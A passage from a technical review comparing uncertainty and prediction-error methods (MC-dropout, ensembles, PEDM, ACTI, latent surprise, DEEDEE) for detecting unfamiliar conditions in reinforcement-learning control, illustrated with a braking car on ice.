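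The spread in that test also depended on the network's activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. The spread kept growing with distance from the data with ReLU, which lets positive signals through and blocks negative ones, but stayed bounded with tanh, which levels off for large inputs. The choice of activation function therefore partly determines how strongly the score reacts to inputs far from the training data.

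### What a single network saves

MC-dropout can be applied to a network that already uses dropout without changing or retraining it. It stores one set of weights, compared with five for an ensemble of five networks. According to Gal and Ghahramani, competing Bayesian methods doubled the number of parameters for a network of the same size. Dropout still assigned higher likelihood to held-out outcomes than two of those methods on ten standard regression datasets. Those outcomes came from the same distribution as the training data, so the comparison tests the quality of the error bars only on in-distribution data. Dropout networks take longer to converge, and Gal and Ghahramani gave theirs ten times as many rounds of training as a rival method, though the running time was comparable.

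MC-dropout needs less training and memory than an ensemble. However, with ten passes per step, a planner needs twice as many predictions as with a five-member ensemble. Running the passes in parallel removes most of the delay but doesn't reduce the computation.

### A spread that need not shrink

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from dropout does not behave like Bayesian uncertainty, because it need not shrink with more data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) restate the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and correct an error in its original derivation.

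The smallest possible network, which multiplies its input x by a single weight w, is enough to show the problem. With dropout on, its output is wx/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. The mean is wx and the variance is

w²x²p/(1 − p)

For w = 1, x = 2 and p = 0.1, the variance is 4 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.44. The number of training examples can affect the variance only by changing w, so a weight of 1 gives 0.44 whether it was fitted on ten points or ten thousand.

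With exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, the variance shrinks as training examples accumulate. Suppose the noise and the prior on w both have a variance of 1 and the training inputs have a mean square of 1. After n examples, the variance of the predicted mean is x²/(n + 1). At x = 2, this is 0.36 after ten examples and 0.0004 after ten thousand.

Osband and colleagues prove a general version. Training any dropout network on many copies of the same dataset leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread are unchanged too. They admit that this case is somewhat contrived, but they also trained a small network with two hidden layers on increasing amounts of data. Its dropout spread did not converge, while that of a bootstrapped ensemble behaved much more reasonably. In their summary of methods, they also mark plain ensembles, which train every member on the full dataset,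 as failing the same requirement.

The objection is less damaging to an alarm than to a claim of Bayesian accuracy. A detector needs a wider spread on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and its AUROC would be the same if every spread were ten times too wide. Dropout training does push in the right direction. For the one-weight network, the expected squared error on a training example (x, y) is

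(y − wx)² + w²x²p/(1 − p)

The second term is the variance of the prediction, so training directly penalises variance only at the training inputs. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, derives the same split for linear regression with many inputs. A large network can reduce the variance penalty by basing its predictions for familiar inputs on many similar units, so that the effects of randomly dropping some of them average out. This is probably the best reason to expect MC-dropout to be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

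A single weight does not have this freedom. If x is the car's speed, the variance at 45 m/s is five times the variance at 20 m/s, even if the training data include a million stops from 45 m/s. The alarm would go off in case B, but only because 45 is larger than 20.

MC-dropout has a related weakness in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If dropout applies only to those units, the variance of the prediction is a weighted sum of their squared outputs. That sum is convex, so the variance between two inputs can never exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs. Suppose a car's training data cover speeds of 0 to 10 m/s and 20 to 30 m/s. For a given braking command, the variance at 15 m/s cannot exceed the larger of the variances at 10 and 20 m/s, even though the training data contain no speeds between them. Deeper networks can in principle avoid this limit, but training is not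 guaranteed to produce one that does.

### Learning the drop rate

Supporters answered Osband by making the drop rate depend on the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. Developers had usually chosen it by training a new network for each candidate value, which is slow for large networks and impractical for a system that keeps collecting data. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a comparison of dynamics models for control, cites this hand-tuning as one reason reinforcement-learning researchers made little use of MC-dropout, and uses concrete dropout instead.

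Concrete dropout learns a separate p for each layer along with the weights. The Bayesian derivation already contains a term that depends on p alone, which ordinary dropout can ignore because its p is fixed:

−(K/N) H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

K is the number of inputs to the layer and N is the number of training examples. H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so minimising this term pushes the drop rate p up towards 0.5. Fitting the data pushes p down, because dropping units adds error. As N grows, the upward push weakens and p falls.

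A technical obstacle remains, since training adjusts quantities by tiny amounts and a unit is either on or off. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the switch with a number between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid((1/t) × [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))])

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. The unit drops out when z is near 1. With p = 0.1, u = 0.5 gives a z of almost exactly 0, and u = 0.95 gives a z of more than 0.999. z is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it changes smoothly with p, so training can adjust p like any other parameter.

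Gal and colleagues tested this on artificial data from a straight line with added noise. As the data grew from ten examples to 10,000, the learned drop rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. They also tested it on a dynamics model for balancing a pendulum on a cart. Concrete dropout matched the reward of earlier work that had fixed the drop rate at 0.1, and both the drop rates and the model's uncertainty fell as the system gathered more episodes.

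*Deep Insights* adds a proof that, for linear regression with unlimited data, the best drop rate is zero and the spread disappears, so learning p removes the original objection at least in that setting. With finite data, learning p answers the objection less well. In the one-weight network, lowering p from 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 divides the variance by between 1.5 and 4, whereas exact inference would divide it by about 900 over the same thousandfold increase in data. This comparison is rough, because the test network was far larger and its weights could also change. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that concrete dropout improves the approximation, but note that it doesn't guarantee how fast the spread shrinks or how far it is from the exact answer. *Deep Insights* also reports mixed results from choosing p this way. For one assumed noise level, a drop rate of 0.5 scored better on the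 training objective than no dropout, but gave worse predictions on held-out data.

A more basic problem for detection is that concrete dropout learns one rate per layer and applies it to every input. Training on another million stops from 20 m/s would also lower the drop rates at 45 m/s, even though the car has learned nothing new about that speed. The weights may still distinguish the two speeds, but the learned rate does not help them do so.

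### Early uses in control

Researchers put dropout to work on robots soon after the Bayesian argument appeared. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, studied a robot that can learn about collisions only by having some, and wanted it to have them at low speed. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of controls and outputs a score f for the risk of a crash. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into a probability. Before that step, Kahn and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty:

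cautious collision probability = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f)

The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the robot's speed to get the collision penalty. If λ is 1 and the mean of f is −3, the cautious probability is 8 per cent in a familiar corridor, where f has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 50 per cent in a strange corridor, where f has a standard deviation of 3. To keep the penalty the same, the robot would have to enter the strange corridor at about 39 per cent of its speed in the familiar one.

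Kahn and colleagues ran the system on a simulated quadrotor, a real one and a real model car. They report substantially fewer dangerous collisions during training than with methods that ignored uncertainty. They estimated uncertainty by combining dropout with bootstrapping, so the result is stronger evidence for acting on uncertainty than for using dropout to estimate it.

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) applies dropout to a policy. A novice policy learns by imitating an expert, and the system must decide at each step which of them should act. The novice never learns to recover from its own mistakes if only the expert acts, but it may do damage if it acts too freely. The system therefore runs the novice N times with dropout on and measures what share of the proposed actions lie within a set distance of the expert's. If the share is large enough, it carries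 out the novice's average action, and otherwise the expert's. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the paper uses a dropout rate of 0.05, a distance of 0.3 and a required share of 0.6.

The measure of safety was the combined system's average reward over 50 episodes, compared with that of the expert acting alone. On HalfCheetah, DropoutDAgger matched the expert, while every other method that let the novice act fell below it. The novice learned about as fast with DropoutDAgger as with those methods. In a second test, a simple simulated car had to leave a 100-metre-square room through a 20-metre exit, using 100 noisy distance readings. DropoutDAgger again matched the expert's safety, and it trained the novice best.

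The most similar baseline applied the same kind of rule but used only the distance between one novice action and the expert's. DropoutDAgger outperformed it, which is some evidence that the spread of the novice's sampled actions was useful. However, the rule always compares against the expert's action, so it also catches a novice that is confidently wrong. A deployed system has no expert to consult at every step. An ensemble version, *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), followed less than a year later.

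### Direct tests against ensembles

*Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the spread separates unfamiliar situations from familiar ones. Instead of a world model, it used networks that estimated the total future reward of each action, and the policy picked the action with the highest estimate. One version used concrete dropout with 40 or 80 passes. The others used ten output heads on shared hidden layers, a form of ensemble that takes little compute, and some added a fixed random function to each head to make the heads differ more.

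They trained each version for 10,000 episodes on one layout, then changed the layout in steps. In a small two-room grid, they moved the start and the goal. In a simulated moon landing, they moved the landing pad from the upper left towards the lower right. The detector flagged a case as unfamiliar if the uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the average for the training layout. They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar cases caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

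The ensembles' scores generally rose as the layouts became stranger, and the best reached 0.903 on the most altered moon-lander layout. Concrete dropout's scores varied widely and had no clear relation to the size of the change. Doubling the number of passes helped a little but not enough.

The uncertainties themselves also favour the ensemble, and unlike F1, they don't depend on choosing a good threshold. In the grid world, the gap between the ensemble's uncertainty in the training layout and in the most altered one grew during training, while dropout's did not. This happened even though the ensemble heads shared their hidden layers, which should have made them prone to the same errors. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite similar findings from image classification, where other researchers suggested that dropout reduces a network's capacity and gives less varied predictions. Their own evidence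 is limited to small networks, two simulated tasks and changes in the input.

*Acting in the Face of Uncertainty* (Van Wolfswinkel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes closer to the use of uncertainty in a world model. Van Wolfswinkel trained latent-state world models on 5 million frames of a miniature version of the video game Breakout. A planner searched up to 32 steps ahead and reduced each predicted reward by a penalty proportional to the standard deviation across five ensemble members or ten dropout passes. For comparison, another planner excluded state-action pairs that were too rare in the training data, but it identified them by consulting the real game, which a deployed system could not do.

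| Planner | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.28 | 0.44 |
| Rare combinations forbidden | 9.89 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble penalty | 10.59 | 1.58 |
| Dropout penalty | 5.61 | 0.34 |

The ensemble scored higher only when the planner applied the penalty, so its gain did not come from averaging five networks alone. Dropout did not benefit from a penalty of any size in this experiment. It scored below the planner with no penalty, but by little more than the uncertainty in the comparison, so the results are more consistent with a penalty that had no effect than with a harmful one. On six other datasets, ranging from near-optimal to random play, dropout did worse than no penalty on most and better on some.

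The averages in the table come from only three training runs per method, and those for the other datasets come from one. Van Wolfswinkel tried fixed drop rates of 0.01 and 0.05 and did not test concrete dropout. The higher rate hurt planning badly when applied to the part of the network that predicts the next latent state. The dropout planner therefore used a weaker model as well as an unhelpful penalty, and van Wolfswinkel suggests that a larger network might be harmed less by dropout.

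## The case for comparing predictions with what happens

Ensemble disagreement and MC-dropout cannot detect the first step on ice because neither uses the outcome of the action. A dynamics-based detector uses that outcome by storing the model's predicted speed, waiting for the car to brake, then reading the new speed and scoring the difference between the two.

Danesh and Fern call this principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure". It requires a model whose errors on normal data are small enough for a large error to stand out, but it does not require several networks to disagree on anomalous inputs.

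### The residual and the likelihood score

The simplest score is the size of the prediction residual, |s′ − ŝ′|, where s′ is the observed next state and ŝ′ is the predicted one. On ice (case C), the score is 19.25 − 17.0 = 2.25 m/s.

Whether the residual is large depends on how much ordinary stops vary. The ensemble's combined prediction has a variance of 0.044, or a standard deviation of 0.21 m/s, so the residual is about 10.7 predicted standard deviations. Gusts of wind would practically never produce a residual that large.

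The likelihood score, −log q(s′ | s, a), accounts for the predicted noise, where q(s′ | s, a) is the probability density the model gives to the observed next state. For a Gaussian prediction, the score is the loss that trained each member of the probabilistic ensemble, plus the constant ½ log 2π, so the detector monitors the same quantity that training made small on familiar data. The table treats the ensemble's combined prediction as a single Gaussian.

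| | Case A: dry, 20 m/s | Case B: dry, 45 m/s | Case C: ice, 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted speed | 17.0 m/s | 41.2 m/s | 17.0 m/s |
| Observed speed | 17.0 m/s | 42.0 m/s | 19.25 m/s |
| Disagreement (spread of the means) | 0.06 m/s | 1.27 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Residual | 0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 2.25 m/s |
| Residual in predicted standard deviations | 0 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Likelihood score | −0.6 | 1.4 | 56.9 |

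The ice shows clearly in the last three rows and not at all in the disagreement row. In case B, by contrast, disagreement is high, but the error is ordinary for such a wide prediction. The likelihood score rises only to the value that an error of two standard deviations would give in case A. Because the brakes work normally, this is a miss only if the operator wants to detect novelty.

### Forecasting with quantiles

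Danesh and Fern built their detector on a recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. The network takes the share as an extra input and returns the matching value. For the car's dry stop, it might return 17.0 m/s for a share of 0.5 and 17.3 m/s for 0.9. Giving the network random shares produces samples from the predicted distribution, which can have any shape. The network is recurrent, which means it has a memory of earlier steps.

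They recorded 10,000 normal runs of a trained policy in each simulated environment. For each measured quantity, such as a joint angle, they trained a network to predict the next value from past observations. During training they sometimes fed the network its own predictions in place of real observations, to prepare it to forecast several steps ahead.

At each step, five such models each draw eight samples of the observation. The step's score is the average absolute distance between these 40 samples and the sensor readings. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) alarm rule then adds up rises in the score, subtracts a small allowance at each step, and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because of the allowance, the total shrinks back after a brief rise but keeps growing if the rise lasts.

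On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 when Danesh and Fern replaced the detector's memory with a fixed window of recent observations. The detector also raised false alarms on roughly 10 per cent of normal steps, which they consider far too many for practical use.

RIQN predicts from past observations and does not receive the action. The omission matters little under a fixed policy, because the observations largely determine the action. But if a driver chooses not to brake, the car stays at 20 m/s, and a detector that doesn't receive the brake command may mistake that for ice.

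### The same networks as PETS, read differently

The detector that Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) present in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* takes the action into account. Called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), it uses the same kind of probabilistic ensemble as PETS, with five bootstrapped members. PETS uses the sampled states to compare plans, whereas PEDM samples states one step ahead and compares them with the state that actually follows.

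Haider and colleagues collect training data from 50 episodes of the policy that PEDM will monitor. They fit the ensemble on 90 per cent of the data and use the rest to set the alarm threshold. During operation, PEDM passes the current state and the chosen action to the ensemble, and each of the five members draws 200 possible next states. After the action, PEDM computes the squared error of each of the 1,000 samples against the observed next state, averaged over the measured quantities. The anomaly score is the smallest of these errors.

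Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum worked best. They reason that one correct prediction is enough to count a transition as normal. If an ordinary gust leaves the car at 17.2 m/s, some sample will almost certainly be very close to that, and the score will be nearly zero. On ice, the closest of the 1,000 samples will typically be about 17.7 m/s, more than 1.5 m/s below the outcome.

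Using the minimum has a drawback in case B. One member predicts 42.0 m/s, exactly the speed the car reaches, so PEDM's score is close to zero even though the other members are wrong. The score discards the disagreement between members, which would be useful to a planner. Discarding it is consistent with the definition Haider and colleagues adopt, under which a situation is out of distribution when the environment's transition function has changed.

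Haider and colleagues also scored the same ensembles by the variance of the samples, which ignores the outcome. On two of four simulated robots this did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.48, while scoring by the smallest prediction error reached 0.96 and 0.89. The networks were identical, so the difference must come from how the detector uses their predictions. They suspect that the ensemble members often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal conditions. Another, simpler explanation for changes such as a heavier body or a weaker motor is that the input may look normal at first.

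PEDM's networks provide a likelihood score, but PEDM does not use it. When there are many measured quantities, small errors in each add up, so an ordinary state can receive a very low likelihood, particularly if the predicted variances are slightly too small. Haider and colleagues found that sampling beat the likelihood by 0.01 in AUROC on a task with five measured quantities and by 0.09 on one with 23.

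### ACTI and ACTI-Forward

Mittag and colleagues return to the likelihood score and try to correct it for transitions that are always hard to predict. Their detector ACTI, for action-conditioned transition irreversibility, trains two small networks on normal runs. The forward network predicts the change from s to s′ given the action. The reverse network receives s′ and the same action and predicts the step back to s. The size of each network's usual errors defines a Gaussian distribution, which converts any new error into a likelihood. The raw score is

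i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

where q_f is the forward likelihood and q_r the reverse one. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, both likelihoods should fall together and leave the difference almost unchanged.

ACTI-Forward drops the reverse network, so its raw score is −log q_f(s′ | s, a). Both versions then calibrate the raw score for each time step:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

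Here i_t is the raw score at step t, and μ(t) and σ(t) are its mean and standard deviation at that step across normal runs. If a simulated lander usually touches down around step 300 and the forces of landing are hard to predict, large errors at step 300 will count as normal. The detector then averages z over the last 20 steps.

Suppose the car's likelihood score in ordinary stops has a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The score of 56.9 on ice then gives a z of about 80, compared with an average of about 0.7 for an ordinary step. A single icy step raises the 20-step average to about 4.7, so an alarm with a threshold of 1 goes off immediately. On a damp road where braking leaves the car at 17.4 m/s instead of 17.0, a typical step has a z of about 2.6. One such step could be caused by a gust, and it barely moves the average. After four of them the average passes 1, and the alarm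 goes off two seconds after the road changed.

Mittag and colleagues measured the same trade-off. For anomalies of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 but increased the delay from about two steps to six. Calibrating each time step separately, instead of using one mean for the whole run, shortened the delay by 16 steps.

The reverse network, which gave ACTI its name, brought no measurable benefit. ACTI-Forward raised its alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it over their original method. They suggest that calibration had already removed the difficulty the reverse network was supposed to cancel. If so, calibration relies on runs that follow a similar timetable. That is reasonable for episodes of a simulated task, which all begin the same way, but a car on an open road has no fixed moment when its errors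 are normally large. Its detector would have to calibrate by situation instead, for example by speed or type of road.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) defines abnormal transitions in a similar way and adds a statistical guarantee.

### Surprise in latent world models

When a world model works from images, many detectors compare latent states instead of pixels. At each step, the Dreamer family of world models produces two probability distributions over the current latent state z. The prior, p(z | h), uses only a summary h of earlier images and actions. The posterior, p(z | h, x), also uses the new image x. Latent surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

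surprise = KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

The divergence, or surprise, measures how far the new image moves the model's estimate of the latent state. Suppose the latent state had two values, "slowing" and "not slowing", and the prior gave "slowing" a probability of 0.95. If the next image raises this to 0.97, the surprise is 0.005. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the surprise is 2.65. Dreamer's training already minimises this divergence on normal data, so the detector needs no extra network.

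Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object to choosing an alarm threshold by hand, since a good choice assumes some knowledge of the anomalies to come. They derive a limit from the model itself. A step counts as normal if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

where h₀ is an empty history. The left side is the surprise. The first term on the right is what the surprise would be if the model predicted with no memory of the past, and it is normally large. The last term measures how much the inferred latent state changes when the model has the image but no history.

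In the two-value example, suppose that with an empty history the prior is 0.5 and the new image moves it to 0.9. For the normal image, the right side is 0.56 − 0.04 = 0.52, above the surprise of 0.005. For the abnormal one, the right side cannot exceed 0.49, so a surprise of 2.65 exceeds the limit. In effect, the alarm goes off when the model predicts the present less well with its history than without it.

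Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in Atari games, simulated robot environments viewed through a camera, and small grid worlds, then changed each environment without retraining the agents. The limit's false-alarm rate was at most 1 per cent in every unaltered environment they report, whereas RIQN's ranged from 17 to 43 per cent on four Atari games. In the game Freeway, the limit detected cars turning invisible almost at once, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

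Changes in physics gave mixed results. When the friction changed for a simulated walker, the AUROC was 0.96 or higher. When the joint damping changed for a four-legged robot, the AUROC was 0.51, and neither RIQN nor a comparison of predicted images did better. Latent surprise can register a change only if the change alters the images and the encoder keeps the difference. Because the limit is fixed, the operator also can't accept more false alarms in exchange for a faster warning. In the Atari game Boxing, the detector took 53 steps on average to detect that a boxer could use only one arm, while the pixel comparison, with its tuned threshold, took 23.

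One experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs can also cause surprise. An agent trained to walk through a door from left to right had never needed to look at the back of the door. When it started on the other side, the detector flagged the view as novel, although the door had not changed. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy in that test from 0.49 to 0.91. Surprise therefore depends on where the policy went during training as well as on the world.

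### Choosing sensors by surprise

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model's surprise to decide which observations a system should rely on. Its method, WISER, is based on the finding that surprise increased with the intensity of sensor noise in both the driving simulator CARLA and Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tasks.

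When there are several sensors, WISER searches for the combination that gives the lowest surprise and passes only that combination to the policy. Checking every combination of seven sensors would require more than 100 comparisons at each step, so it uses a shorter search that performed about as well. Zollicoffer and colleagues switched off random sensors during training so that a missing sensor would not itself cause surprise.

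When there is only one sensor, WISER cannot switch to another, so it measures how badly the world model reconstructs the current image without using any history. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, WISER discards the image and continues from the model's predicted latent state. When an acceptable image arrives, it realigns the internal state with the observation. Despite the paper's title, the rejection score uses only the current image and does not compare it with a prediction.

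In CARLA, Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted up to five sensors with noise, glare, flickering brightness or delay. The ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while WISER's declined only mildly. An agent that had also trained with missing sensors, but could not choose among them, remained vulnerable to glare and delay. This suggests that choosing among sensors helped beyond the effect of the training. In a separate test on Cosmos, a video-generation model, rejecting corrupted frames raised an average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810.

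All these tests corrupted the observations and left the world unchanged, and in the multi-sensor tests at least one sensor always worked. The method would be misleading on ice, where the observations would be right and the model's prediction wrong. Every working camera would show that the car had failed to slow, and the least surprising sensor might be the one that showed the skid least clearly. A system that fell back on its own predictions would continue as if the car were braking normally. High surprise shows that the model and the observations disagree, but the system needs other evidence to decide which is wrong.

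### Hard to predict or abnormal?

The most serious objection to residuals is that some ordinary events are hard to predict. A ball may bounce either way off an edge, and a small model may never learn the exact forces when a robot's foot hits the ground. To address this, PEDM accepts a transition if any sampled outcome matches it, and ACTI-Forward calibrates against normal runs.

In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) divide each residual by the standard deviation the world model predicts for it, then average the results over a short window. An error of 0.4 m/s scores 4 if the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 m/s, but only 1 if it is 0.4 m/s. The correction is only as good as the model's noise predictions. As case B shows, a large predicted standard deviation can also give an error a low score when the situation is unfamiliar.

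AWARE monitors a crane through external cameras. Alongside the world model, it trains a network to estimate hidden properties, such as motor strength, from recent motion. If the world model received the new estimate whenever a motor weakened, its predictions would become accurate again and the residual would shrink, so a detector that relies on the residual could miss the fault. Beddow and colleagues therefore predict using the properties estimated during normal operation. AWARE raises an alarm if either the residual or the estimated properties move too far from normal.

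AWARE was trained in simulation and tested on 240 runs of a real robotic crane with five human operators. Eighty runs were normal, 40 included a collision, and 120 had one motor that slowed or stopped. AWARE classified anomalies 26 per cent better than the strongest alternative with noisy camera data, and 3 per cent better with precise motion tracking. With the noisy data, it also identified the failing motor 88 per cent of the time, for faults within the range covered by training. These results show that prediction errors can be useful on real hardware with poor sensors, but the gains come from the whole system, so they do not measure the separate value of dividing by predicted noise.

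Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev give the strongest recent evidence for the objection in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026). They rendered videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half the videos the sphere stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only through the opening. They showed V-JEPA2-G, a general-purpose video model, the first 12 of 48 frames and measured the error of its latent predictions for the rest.

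In both settings, the average error was higher when the sphere stopped, so it depended on the type of motion regardless of whether that motion was physically possible. A threshold fitted on separate scenes flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform. Its balanced accuracy, which gives possible and impossible videos equal weight, was 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

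That result is a reason not to apply one threshold to a general video model. It matters less for a detector whose model has learned one machine's normal behaviour and receives its actions. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that receive actions, and giving them the wrong action raised the prediction error, as supporters would hope. But changing the colours in the images also raised it, even though the physical state stayed the same. Responding to new colours may be reasonable for a detector of any unfamiliar condition, but it would mislead an operator who reads the alarm as evidence of ice.

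### A warning that comes after the action

The car travels nearly 10 metres in its first half-second on ice, before the detector can compare any prediction with what happened. Disagreement offers no earlier warning of ice, though. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, ensemble disagreement took an average of 27 steps to raise an alarm, while a plain residual took 12 at about the same false-alarm rate.

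Measuring more often has limited benefit because it makes each residual smaller. If the car checked its speed every 0.05 seconds, the first prediction on ice would be 19.7 m/s and the outcome 19.925 m/s. A speedometer with an error of 0.2 m/s could easily produce that 0.225 m/s residual by chance, so the detector would still have to collect several readings, as CUSUM and the 20-step average do.

Some researchers try to give the warning earlier. *MAIA* (2026) describes a system for robots that handle objects. To anticipate anomalies, the system predicts how contact will develop, using camera images, planned actions and measured forces. This can warn of trouble that follows from the plan or that the force sensors already register, but not of ice that has not yet affected any measurement.

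A more serious limit is that imagined rollouts have no outcomes to compare with the predictions. If a planner is considering accelerating to an unfamiliar 45 m/s, there is no residual to use as a warning before it acts. Supporters can reply that most planners carry out only the first action of a plan, so a large residual can stop the system from relying on the model for the next one. This helps when the world has already changed, but it comes too late if the first action is irreversible.

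One system can provide both signals. PEDM's ensemble makes predictions before the action and receives the outcome afterward, so a planner could use the members' disagreement to reject unfamiliar plans, and a monitor could use the residual to check the plan under way. Computing the residual takes one extra subtraction per measured quantity for each prediction.

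## Which detectors do best in simulated control tasks

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose the faults they test it on. A shared benchmark runs several detectors on the same episodes with the same faults, which makes their scores comparable.

In an early study, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) tested only methods that measure uncertainty: ensembles, MC-dropout and MC-DropConnect, which switches off random connections between units instead of whole units. They changed physical parameters such as gravity in CartPole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Pendulum, where it swings a pendulum upright. In the video game Pong, they added noise and blur to the images. Ensembles detected the changes best in CartPole and Pong, and MC-dropout did best in Pendulum.

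These results support ensembles only modestly, because each method's score comes from its own best settings and there is no dropout score for Pong. The benchmark also left out prediction error, so it doesn't show whether using the outcome of an action helps detection.

### Noise that depends on its own past

By 2024, the strongest published detector was PEDM, which scores an ensemble's sampled predictions against the observed next state. Nasvytis and colleagues argued that the usual tests suited it too well. Those tests add fresh random noise at every step or make one lasting change, such as stronger gravity. A smudge on a camera lens does neither, because it causes errors that carry over from one reading to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues imitated such errors with noise that follows the rule

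Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a new random amount and φ sets how much of the previous noise remains. With φ = 0.95, the noise wanders slowly instead of jumping about. In a second version, each value depends on the noise two steps earlier.

Each policy trained with independent noise already present. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated, but its magnitude stayed the same. A detector therefore had to identify a change in the pattern of the noise, because noise itself was normal.

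A sensor fault that makes successive errors correlated can make a world model's predictions more accurate. Suppose the errors of a car's speedometer have a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If successive errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.28 m/s. If their correlation is 0.95, that figure falls to 0.06 m/s. A prediction residual depends on two successive readings, so it tends to shrink when the fault begins, and an alarm for large residuals does not go off.

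Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, identifies unusual cases without making predictions. It computes 794 statistics from the last ten values of each measured quantity, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation with earlier values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. This method repeatedly splits the training data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate a case from the rest, with unusual cases needing fewer splits.

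When correlated noise affected the observations, DEXTER's AUROC averaged 0.83 and PEDM's 0.59. When the noise disturbed the true state, the averages were 0.70 and 0.57. PEDM did well in one group of tests, scoring 0.81 to 0.87 when one-step correlated noise affected the observations of Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target.

PEDM did better than DEXTER, however, on severe faults of the usual kind. In CartPole, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on faults such as a constant error in the action, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues also gave both detectors a CUSUM alarm, which adds up scores over time. With this alarm, PEDM took at most three steps on average to detect each severe CartPole fault, while DEXTER took at least 50.

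A detector could have a high AUROC and still raise its alarm too late. When a severe outside force acted on Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, but its alarm took 200.8 steps on average, about the length of an episode. Its scores ranked anomalous steps above normal ones almost perfectly but hardly ever reached the alarm threshold.

### Two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept DEXTER's isolation forests but replaced its 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the last ten readings. The other is the similarity between the newest reading and the rest:

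k = s × exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the newest reading and each earlier one. The constants s and σ control the scale and sensitivity.

A window of four speed readings shows how the two statistics complement each other. With s = 1.5 and σ = 1, the readings 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 and 20.0 m/s have a mean of 20.0 and a similarity of 1.47. If the last reading jumps to 21.0, the mean rises only to 20.25, but the similarity drops to 0.07. If a fault adds 1 m/s to all four readings, the mean rises to 21.0 and the similarity doesn't change.

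The table gives average AUROCs for the three detectors. The correlated-noise tests used CartPole and Reacher, and the other faults come from the earlier benchmark by Haider and colleagues.

| Tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Minor faults, Reacher | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
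| Severe faults, Reacher | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

DEEDEE outscored PEDM in 23 of the 24 correlated-noise tests. It also outscored PEDM on nine of ten faults in Pusher, where a simulated arm pushes an object, so PEDM's advantage on severe faults does not extend to every task. Training took about two seconds for DEEDEE, four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEEDEE needed both the mean and the similarity for reliable results. In one CartPole test, it scored 0.50 with the similarity alone, 0.70 with the mean alone and 0.77 with both.

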